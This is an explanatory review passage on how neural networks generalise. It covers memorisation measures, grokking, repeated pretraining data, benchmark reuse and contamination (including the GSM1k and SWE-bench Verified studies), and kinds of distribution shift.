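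The last approach has produced the most specific results. Batterman and Woodward, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, argue that deep networks succeed on photographs because natural images have distinctive statistics, including correlations among many pixels at once and patterns that repeat across scales. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. If so, justifying a prior requires evidence about each kind of data, and a prior that works for photographs may work badly for hospital records.

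## Memorisation of individual examples

A network that favours simple functions can still memorise individual training examples, which means storing information about an example beyond what the general pattern supplies. A correct answer on a training example doesn't prove memorisation, because the network may have learned to work out that answer from the other examples. Detecting memorisation requires comparing the network with a model that was trained without the example or that captures only the general pattern.

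### Two definitions

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares networks trained with and without the example. For a training method $A$, a training set $S$ and an example $(x_i, y_i)$, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. If 98% of networks label an X-ray correctly after training on it, but only 30% do so without it, its score is 0.68. Averaged over the training set, the score has the same expected value as the generalisation gap. For Inception in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the average score was therefore about 0.14 on true labels and 0.90 on random ones.

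Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count bits. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. Memorisation is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond a reference model, which stands for the general pattern:

$$\text{bits memorised} = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

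The table applies both definitions to a correct sum, a rare fact and a mislabelled image.

| Training example | Leave-one-out score | Bits beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The value of $2^{100}$, for models that can calculate | about 0 | about 0 |
| A clinic's seven-digit phone number, in one document | about 1 | about 23 |
| The same phone number, in five documents | about 0 | about 23 |
| A photograph of a cat, labelled "dog" | about 1 | about 7 |

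The sum is Morris and colleagues' example. Its answer has 31 digits, which would take about 103 bits to store if they were arbitrary. But a model or reference model that can calculate gets the digits right without having seen the sum.

No general pattern predicts a phone number, so a model that knows one must have stored it. If five documents contain the number, a model trained without one of them can still learn it from the other four, so the leave-one-out score falls to about zero even though the model still stores the number. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, reports that documents with low scores are generally templated text with many near-copies in the training data.

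Networks trained without the mislabelled photograph classify it as "cat", so its score is close to 1. For the last column, the reference gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 and the trained network gives it 0.99.

The bit count needs only one finished model, but it depends heavily on the reference. In their experiments on text, Morris and colleagues used a reference trained on a larger set that included the model's own training data. If the reference has also stored the phone number, the measure does not count it as memorised.

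Many studies use a simpler test and count a passage as memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it. Morris and colleagues object that a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any text. After training on enough deduplicated text, their models could still complete some training passages from the opening words, but they completed unseen passages at almost the same rate.

### How much a language model can store

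Morris and colleagues measured how many bits small language models can memorise by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a string carries 704. Learning one string doesn't help the model predict another, so every bit it saves in encoding a string comes from memorisation.

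The number of memorised bits rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Individual models trained with 16-bit numbers ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add storage. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

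On real text, the models also memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorised less and learned general patterns instead. Held-out loss rose as the dataset size approached capacity and fell quickly once it exceeded capacity. This is double descent, with dataset size and capacity both measured in bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

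Their example of a modern language model has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Divided evenly, that is

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.002 \text{ bits per token}$$

or roughly one bit for every 520 tokens. The real average must be lower still, since the model also needs capacity for grammar and general knowledge. The calculation extrapolates a long way, because the models behind the figure of 3.6 had at most 20 million parameters.

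Morris and colleagues tested a related prediction on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They used model size and data size to predict how well a passage's loss would show whether the passage had been in the training data. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They observed 0.96 and 0.98 where they had predicted 0.95, but only 0.71 and 0.66 where they had predicted 0.75. For models with at least 100 training tokens per parameter, they predict a score of 0.5 for the average passage.

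### Why models still store some passages

A model can store some passages completely even when the average is low. Suppose a good model needs 3 bits per token to encode an unfamiliar passage of 64 tokens, or 192 bits in total. The model with 8 billion parameters could store 150 million such passages word for word, and they would make up only 0.06% of its training text.

A model benefits more from storing a passage that is repeated in its training data. Storing the passage takes 192 bits of capacity whether it occurs once or 1,000 times, but with 1,000 copies, storing it reduces the total training loss by 192,000 bits. Each copy also moves the weights in nearly the same direction during training.

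Rare text is hard to predict from general patterns, so memorising it reduces the training loss more. Morris and colleagues studied a model whose mostly English training data exceeded its capacity, and found that it more strongly memorised documents with more rare words. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised sequences contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. The researchers had removed duplicates from the data, so repeated documents can't explain the memorisation.

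### Do rare cases make memorisation necessary?

Feldman argues that a learning algorithm has to memorise rare examples to get close to the lowest possible error. He treats the data as a mixture of many kinds of example, such as different bird species photographed from different angles, and assumes that an algorithm can't make good predictions about a kind until it has seen an example of it.

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 X-rays, and exactly one shows a certain unusual chest deformity. If one patient in 50,000 has the deformity, memorising that X-ray's label will help with one future patient in 50,000. If only one in 50 million has it, memorising the label is practically useless. A training method can't tell from a single X-ray which is true, so it can't learn the rare kinds that recur without also memorising useless ones. If it ignores every X-ray that is the only one of its kind, it will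 miss many kinds that do recur.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on each one that the method fails to fit:

$$\text{expected error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples not fitted}]$$

A single example is one whose kind appears only once in the training set. The price $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of such a kind. With frequencies $\alpha$ and $n$ training examples, it is

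$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, guessing gets a tenth of these examples right, so not memorising adds about $0.9 \times 0.17 \times 0.47$, or 7 percentage points, to the error. The lowest possible error is about 15%, so a method that doesn't memorise would have an error of at least 22%.

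The result depends on many kinds having a frequency near $1/n$. If the data contained only common kinds and extremely rare ones, $\tau_1$ would be close to zero and memorisation would have almost no benefit.

The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a kind of example appears only once and its label is probably right, it is best to trust the label, even though this sometimes means memorising an error. With two equally likely classes and 10% wrong labels, failing to memorise such examples adds 0.8 times as much error as it would if every label were right. Memorising the cat labelled "dog" is unnecessary and may do harm, because the other cat photographs already show the right answer.

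Memorising useful rare examples lowers the expected error, so it isn't overfitting, although it widens the generalisation gap. Feldman's argument also gives a reason to fit every label, which the theory of benign overfitting lacks. Under that theory's conditions, methods that don't fit the noise predict just as well.

### The test on images

Measuring Feldman's score directly would require retraining many times for every example, which means millions of runs for a data set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training each network on a random 70% of the data. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, so about 2,800 networks trained on any given image and about 1,200 did not. Comparing these two groups gives a memorisation score for every training image and shows how much each training image affects accuracy on every test image.

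On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen images. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

The theory also predicts that a memorised image helps with test images of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, covering 8.9% of the test images, and most of those test images depended on a single training image. In MNIST, where the digits vary little, they found only 35 pairs.

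Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the drop came from the paired test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This is good evidence that memorising a particular image can help a network classify a few similar images while hardly affecting the rest.

Some of the benefit of memorisation comes from flaws in the data sets. Pairs with an effect above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, though more than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects. Most memorised images had no large measured effect on any single test image. Of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images with a memorisation score above 0.25, at most 1,015 were in the pairs. The rest may be the useless examples that Feldman says a method can't avoid memorising, but the experiment doesn't show that a better method would have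 to memorise them.

### Later evidence and objections

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, counts its results as support for the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features. In its experiments with sums of three digits, memorisation also helped on combinations outside the training distribution.

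*When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* reaches a stronger conclusion than Feldman's. It describes prediction problems in which any sufficiently accurate method must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. According to the 2025 survey, it's unclear how far such results apply to more typical data sets.

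Devansh Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that regularisation could make networks worse at fitting random labels with little loss of accuracy on true ones. This seems to contradict Feldman's later work. Feldman and Zhang reply that those networks still memorised many of the random labels and fit the true training data almost perfectly, so the experiment didn't test learning without memorisation.

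Differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model, comes closer to such a test. Feldman cites results in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The drop in accuracy fits his theory, but private training adds noise to the updates, which can also harm the learning of common patterns.

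Whether memorisation is necessary also depends on what a method can infer from other examples. Feldman says that the kinds in his model depend on how the learning method represents the data. A network that has already learned a lot about anatomy might recognise the chest deformity without a labelled example, and so not need to memorise one.

Memorisation can also hide the fact that a network has learned a bad general pattern. Suppose again that hospital A sends its sickest patients to one X-ray machine. A network can predict illness from the machine and memorise the exceptions, which brings its training loss close to zero and leaves little training signal for learning the signs of disease. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues show in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that this combination generalises badly. Feldman's argument concerns error on the training distribution, so it doesn't establish how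 well a network will perform at other hospitals.

### Grokking

Memorisation can also be a temporary stage in training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described what they called grokking, in which networks fit their training data early, performed badly on held-out data for a long time, and then abruptly reached near-perfect accuracy on it.

A standard task is division modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because $2 \times 5 = 10$, which leaves a remainder of 3. The network trains on half of the possible divisions and is tested on the rest. It can fit the training half by storing a table of answers or by learning a rule, but only the rule works on the other half. While the network relies on the table, the training examples have memorisation scores close to 1. Once it has learned the rule, their scores fall to about zero, although training accuracy hasn't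 changed.

Researchers disagree about why grokking occurs, that is, why a network learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Vikrant Varma and colleagues argue that the rule can produce the same outputs with smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues instead attribute the delay to a late change in the network's features. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since grokking also occurs without explicit regularisation. The underlying change can also be gradual even when accuracy rises abruptly. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on modular addition began to form its mechanism for the task before held-out accuracy improved.

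In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) ask why some model sizes show the delay and others don't. They measured how many passes through the data small transformers needed to reach 99% held-out accuracy on modular division, and how many the same transformers needed to fit 99% of an equally large set of random labels, which the models could only memorise.

They found three regimes:

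- The smallest models fit neither the training data nor the held-out data.
- Somewhat larger models learned the rule faster than they could memorise, and generalised without delay.
- Still larger models memorised first and grokked later.

Capacity alone doesn't explain where grokking begins. For $p = 113$, the training half contains 6,328 divisions, whose answers would take about 43,000 bits to store. Song and Ye's models stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorise the answers. But models well above that size still learned the rule without delay. Morris and colleagues found a much higher capacity, 3.6 bits per parameter, but they used different models and data, so neither figure is a general constant.

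Memorisation is slow when the data take up a large share of the model's capacity. In one set of runs, the time to memorise was about $12\,e^{11.1f}$ passes over the data, where $f$ is the share of capacity that the data would fill. That is about 3,100 passes when $f$ is one half and about 37 when it is one tenth. Making the model larger speeds up memorisation more than it speeds up learning the rule, so in a large enough model memorisation comes first.

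The model size at which the two times were equal predicted almost perfectly how ten primes would rank by the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988). But consistent grokking began in models about 32% smaller than predicted. Formulas fitted to those primes also predicted that, for primes above about 168, no model size would grok in every run. Song and Ye found five sizes that did, spread across the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none for 193, 197 or 199.

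The tasks were all modular arithmetic, where a compact rule predicts every answer. Natural language mixes rules with facts such as phone numbers, which further training cannot turn into a rule. The method also needs recalibrating for each training set-up, and the results for different depths and starting weights were inconclusive. Its measure of time to generalise may also include some memorisation.

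A network can memorise its training data and still learn useful structure. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that networks trained on random labels pick up structure in the images that can speed up later training on new images.

### Repeating data in language-model pretraining

Grokking can take hundreds or thousands of passes through the same data. Language models usually make far fewer passes during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text, but developers who run short of new text have to repeat what they have. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes gave almost the same held-out loss as an equal amount of new text. The benefit then faded. In their formula, $U$ unique tokens repeated $R$ times after the first pass are worth

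$$U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

new tokens, with $R^*$ about 15. Four passes are then worth about 3.7 times the unique text, ten passes about 7.8 times, and no number of passes more than about 16 times.

Repeating a small part of the training data many times can do more damage than repeating all of it evenly. Danny Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2022 that when 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of the training text, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one half its size. A plausible reason is that the model used much of its capacity to memorise the repeated data.

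Extra passes over the same data can raise the loss, which Muennighoff's formula cannot represent. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues trained models on repeated passes over 200 million tokens and found that adding passes and parameters eventually led to overfitting. With the best weight decay, about 30 times the usual strength, performance kept improving as the models got larger.

The training task also affects how long repeated text remains useful. In 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found that language models trained to fill in randomly hidden words could reuse the same text for about 100 passes before its value dropped much. Each pass hides different words, so the model rarely gets exactly the same problem twice.

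## Held-out scores inflated by reused and leaked test sets

A network's held-out score is an unbiased estimate of its expected accuracy only if the held-out examples played no part in producing or choosing the network. This condition often fails. Developers reuse a test set when they try many models on it and keep the one with the highest score, whose lead is partly due to luck on those examples. Test sets also leak into training data, which is called contamination. A network trained on test items, or close copies of them, may answer them from memory.

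Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination, but entrants can still overfit to it through repeated use because each reported score reveals a little about the hidden answers. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

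### How much repeated scoring can reveal

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set scores about 51.6% by chance. If the participant then flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, the 1,000 sets average about 50.4%, and a majority vote among them scores about 60%. On new questions, the same method still scores 50%.

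In this attack, the inflation grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of questions. Feldman et al. (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite this as the worst case for two classes and prove that the worst case is milder with many classes. Blum and Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard reports a new score only if it clearly beats the participant's previous best, which withholds most of the feedback the attack needs.

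Tuning a model may inflate its test score much less than deliberately attacking the test set would. Measuring the inflation requires new test examples.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the same collection of 80 million small pictures and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original. The resulting test set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period, paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed the right object, and kept 10,000 of them.

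They then ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Write $T$ and $P$ for the old test set and its distribution, and $T'$ and $P'$ for the new ones. The increase in error then has three parts:

$$\hat{R}_{T'} - \hat{R}_{T} = \underbrace{(R_P - \hat{R}_T)}_{\text{effect of reuse}} + \underbrace{(R_{P'} - R_P)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}_{T'} - R_{P'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

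Sampling error is too small to explain the fall, because with 10,000 new images it stays within about 1 point 95% of the time. The other two parts can't be separated for a single model because nobody knows $R_P$. Recht and colleagues therefore compared models from about a decade of research.

Later models extended their lead on the new images, although test-set reuse should have shrunk it. The ranking also hardly changed, whereas strong reuse effects would have moved some heavily tuned models down. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so two models that scored 90% and 95% on the old test would score about 79% and 88% on the new one. On ImageNet, each additional point of old accuracy corresponded to 1.11 additional points of new accuracy.

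A small fall in accuracy may not show that a network with 98% accuracy escaped the effects of reuse, because slightly harder images might turn few of its correct answers wrong. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that can account for this. It assumes that the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution and that the new images are harder by the same amount for every network. Each network's accuracy should then fall by the same amount when converted into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The last column of the table applies this conversion to their figures.

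| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Fall in points | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

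On CIFAR-10, the converted fall is almost the same for the weakest and strongest models, as it would be if the images were uniformly harder. On ImageNet, it is slightly larger for the strongest model. The difference is about 1.4 points of accuracy, which could reflect a small effect of test-set reuse but is not much larger than the sampling error.

### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

The comparison between models can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's old score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this but favor the distribution gap as the explanation, partly because small changes in how they chose images had large effects on accuracy. For each image, they recorded the share of crowd workers who had selected it as showing its class. This share averaged 73% in the test set described above, close to the 71% they measured for the original images, and accuracy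 fell by 11.8 points on average. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points in a version with an average share of 85% and rose by 2.1 points in one with 93%.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that matching the shares had made the new test harder. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the shares were noisy. The Flickr pool contained many unclear images, and some got a high share by luck. An image from that pool with a share of 70% was therefore probably less clear than an original ImageNet image with the same share. When the team had 40 workers judge each image again, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones.

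After correcting for this bias, they attribute 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop to less clear images, which leaves 3.6 ± 1.5 points. This remainder includes the effects of reuse and of any other differences between the two sets. Reuse can therefore account for only a few points, unless the new images were easier in some other way.

A cleaner test would use examples from the original collection that had stayed hidden. MNIST comes close, because its creators assembled 60,000 test digits but only 10,000 remained in use. *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed the 50,000 lost digits and used them to check 25 years of results. Engstrom and colleagues count it among the replications that found little evidence of overfitting from test-set reuse.

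The effect may be mild partly because image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. If two models agree on most images, chance can affect the difference between their scores only on the rest, so choosing the higher-scoring model overfits the test set less. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports, from both theory and experiments, that this similarity lets a test set be reused more times before its scores become unreliable.

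### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides a test of reuse that usually avoids the distribution gap. It randomly splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public scores during the competition and can use them to tune their models, but they see their private scores only at the end. With a random split, both parts come from the same distribution, so a consistently higher public score is evidence of reuse.

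Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points, and the public score did not tend to be higher. Five had larger gaps, but one of these had a non-random split and the others had very small test sets or data from only seven people.

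The best submissions are more likely to have adapted to the public part. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the public and private scores of the top 10% differed by about 1 point at most, and in one case the private scores were higher. Roelofs and colleagues found more gaps than a simple model of chance predicts, especially among top submissions, but with test sets this large, even a tiny systematic difference is statistically detectable. They suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, 100 times the size of the ARC Prize's private set.

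*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) draws the more pessimistic conclusion that participants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Its examples include the competitions with the largest differences between public and private scores. These show that large gaps occur but not how often, because the competitions were selected for their large gaps. A non-random split of the test data could also have caused some of the gaps.

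### What a lower score on a new test can mean

For language models, contamination is the greater concern, because their training data include much of the public internet. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large public training corpus, for test questions and flagged 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, as contaminated. Such a search can show that test items are in the data, but not how much they raised a model's score. It also requires access to the training data, which most leading developers don't publish.

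The effect on the score depends on how good the model already is. If a model would solve a share $p$ of new questions and has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the test, its score is about

$$p + c\,(1-p)$$

A model that has memorised 20% of a test's answers and can solve half of new questions scores 60% on that test instead of 50%. If it can solve 95% of new questions, the same memorisation raises its score only to 96%. A strong model can therefore score almost the same on an old test and a new one even if much of the old test leaked.

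Researchers who can't see the training data often write a new test and compare scores. A fall can have several causes, which tend to affect different models:

| Cause of the lower score | Models that fall most | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| Old items leaked into training data | Those trained after the old test came out | Unchanged |
| Developers reused the old test | Those tuned most heavily on it | Unchanged |
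| New items are harder | All, including those older than the old test | Usually higher |
| New items are of a different kind | Those whose training data lack that kind | May be unchanged |

Several of these causes can operate at once. How hard an image is for people only roughly predicts how hard it is for networks. In a small check by Recht and colleagues, people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images that networks found hardest as on the original ones.

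### Fresh arithmetic problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. Human writers produced the new problems without help from any language model, matching GSM8k's mix of solution lengths. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded those where the answers disagreed. The answers in the final set are about the same size as those in GSM8k.

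The new problems don't seem to be harder than the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8k each scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The affected models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

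To look for leakage, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract reports 0.36 as the squared correlation.) The exceptions suggest that leakage is only part of the explanation. One of the most overfit models assigned the test text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data and showed almost no drop. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or reused the test set by choosing between versions of a model based on their GSM8k scores.

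The leading models' scores may have dropped only slightly because their developers filtered the training data well, or because the models could solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leakage. The formula above is also consistent with this explanation.

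### Problems from before and after a training cutoff

Developers often announce a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. *Test of Time* (2025) describes a way to look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its cutoff, since only the earlier ones could have leaked into training. This avoids writing a new test, but it assumes that the earlier and later problems are equally hard.

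*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) applied the method to competition mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 1.0 marks higher, out of 7, on problems from before its cutoff, and OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.4 higher. All three models did better on the older International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but results for some other competitions were mixed or reversed. Contamination can't explain a reversal, so the problems must also have differed in difficulty or in some other way.

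*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a larger effect when it tested models on forecasting questions. Models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions whose outcome was known before their training cutoff. A model can benefit without having seen the question itself if its training data includes a news report of the outcome. The models' ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with their ranking on the 94 uncontaminated ones. Some of the difference between the rankings is probably due to chance, since an accuracy measured on 94 questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

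Comparing two models with different training cutoffs can help control for difficulty, because both answer the same problems and a general change in difficulty would affect both. If the model with the later cutoff leads by 10 points on problems published between the two cutoffs but by only 4 on problems newer than both, leakage is a plausible source of the other 6 points.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

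SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports both faulty tests, which lower scores, and leaked tasks, which raise them.

The faulty tests make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for additional features. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these tasks for their difficulty. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of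 the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI found evidence of leakage in a separate experiment, in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to make them reveal details they could know only from training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of one fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a task's description and fix when given little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes and could have revealed them to the models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strong cases for this.

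Leaked information can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. If all 31 solutions depended on leaked information, the leaks would account for 6.2 points of the model's score.

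OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training, and has stopped reporting the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audit is good evidence that some tasks leaked to all three models, but it doesn't report how many leaked or how much the leaks raised scores. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases using the same questioning, and no model reproduced a complete fix. To measure the inflation on SWE-bench Verified, researchers would need new tasks from the same projects, dated after the models' training cutoffs and with carefully checked tests.

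## Distribution shift and what training data cannot settle

A held-out set measures a network's error only on the training distribution, even if nobody has reused or leaked the set. How much the error changes on a new distribution depends partly on how that distribution differs from the training distribution.

### Three kinds of shift

We can write a distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$ as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. Each standard kind of shift changes one factor and keeps the other fixed.

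| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | A vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night |
| Label shift | Frequency of labels, $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | Relation of label to input, $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | Doctors lower the blood pressure that counts as high |

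The night-time example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept shift can occur where classes depend on a frame of reference.

Label shift usually also changes the probability of each label given an input. Suppose a certain shadow is nine times as common on the X-rays of patients with pneumonia as on those of other patients. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 50% chance of having the disease. If an epidemic raises that share to 30%, the chance rises to 79%, even though the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

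Real cases often mix the three. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Suppose 20% of lesions are cancerous, and doctors mark 90% of these but only 10% of the harmless ones. An unmarked lesion in the training data then has a 2.7% chance of being cancerous. If patients use the network before seeing a doctor, no lesion is marked, and the chance is 20%. The inputs and the chance that an unmarked lesion is cancerous have both changed, and only the overall frequency of cancer is the same.

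The definitions also fail for inputs that never occur in training, because $P(y \mid x)$ is undefined for them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes using optimal transport to pair inputs from the two distributions, then comparing the labels within each pair.

### Where the guarantee for held-out error fails

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average loss on held-out examples from $P$ is probably close to $R_P(f)$. The inequality still holds if the network is then used on $Q$, but it doesn't bound the difference between that average and $R_Q(f)$, the expected loss on $Q$. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that the standard generalisation bound therefore fails across distributions.

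Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of daytime images and 30% of night-time images, and 99% of the training distribution is daytime. Its expected error on that distribution is about 2.3%, and testing it on a million held-out images from the same distribution would measure this to within about 0.03 percentage points. If half the images were taken at night, its expected error would be 16%.

### Functions that agree wherever there are data

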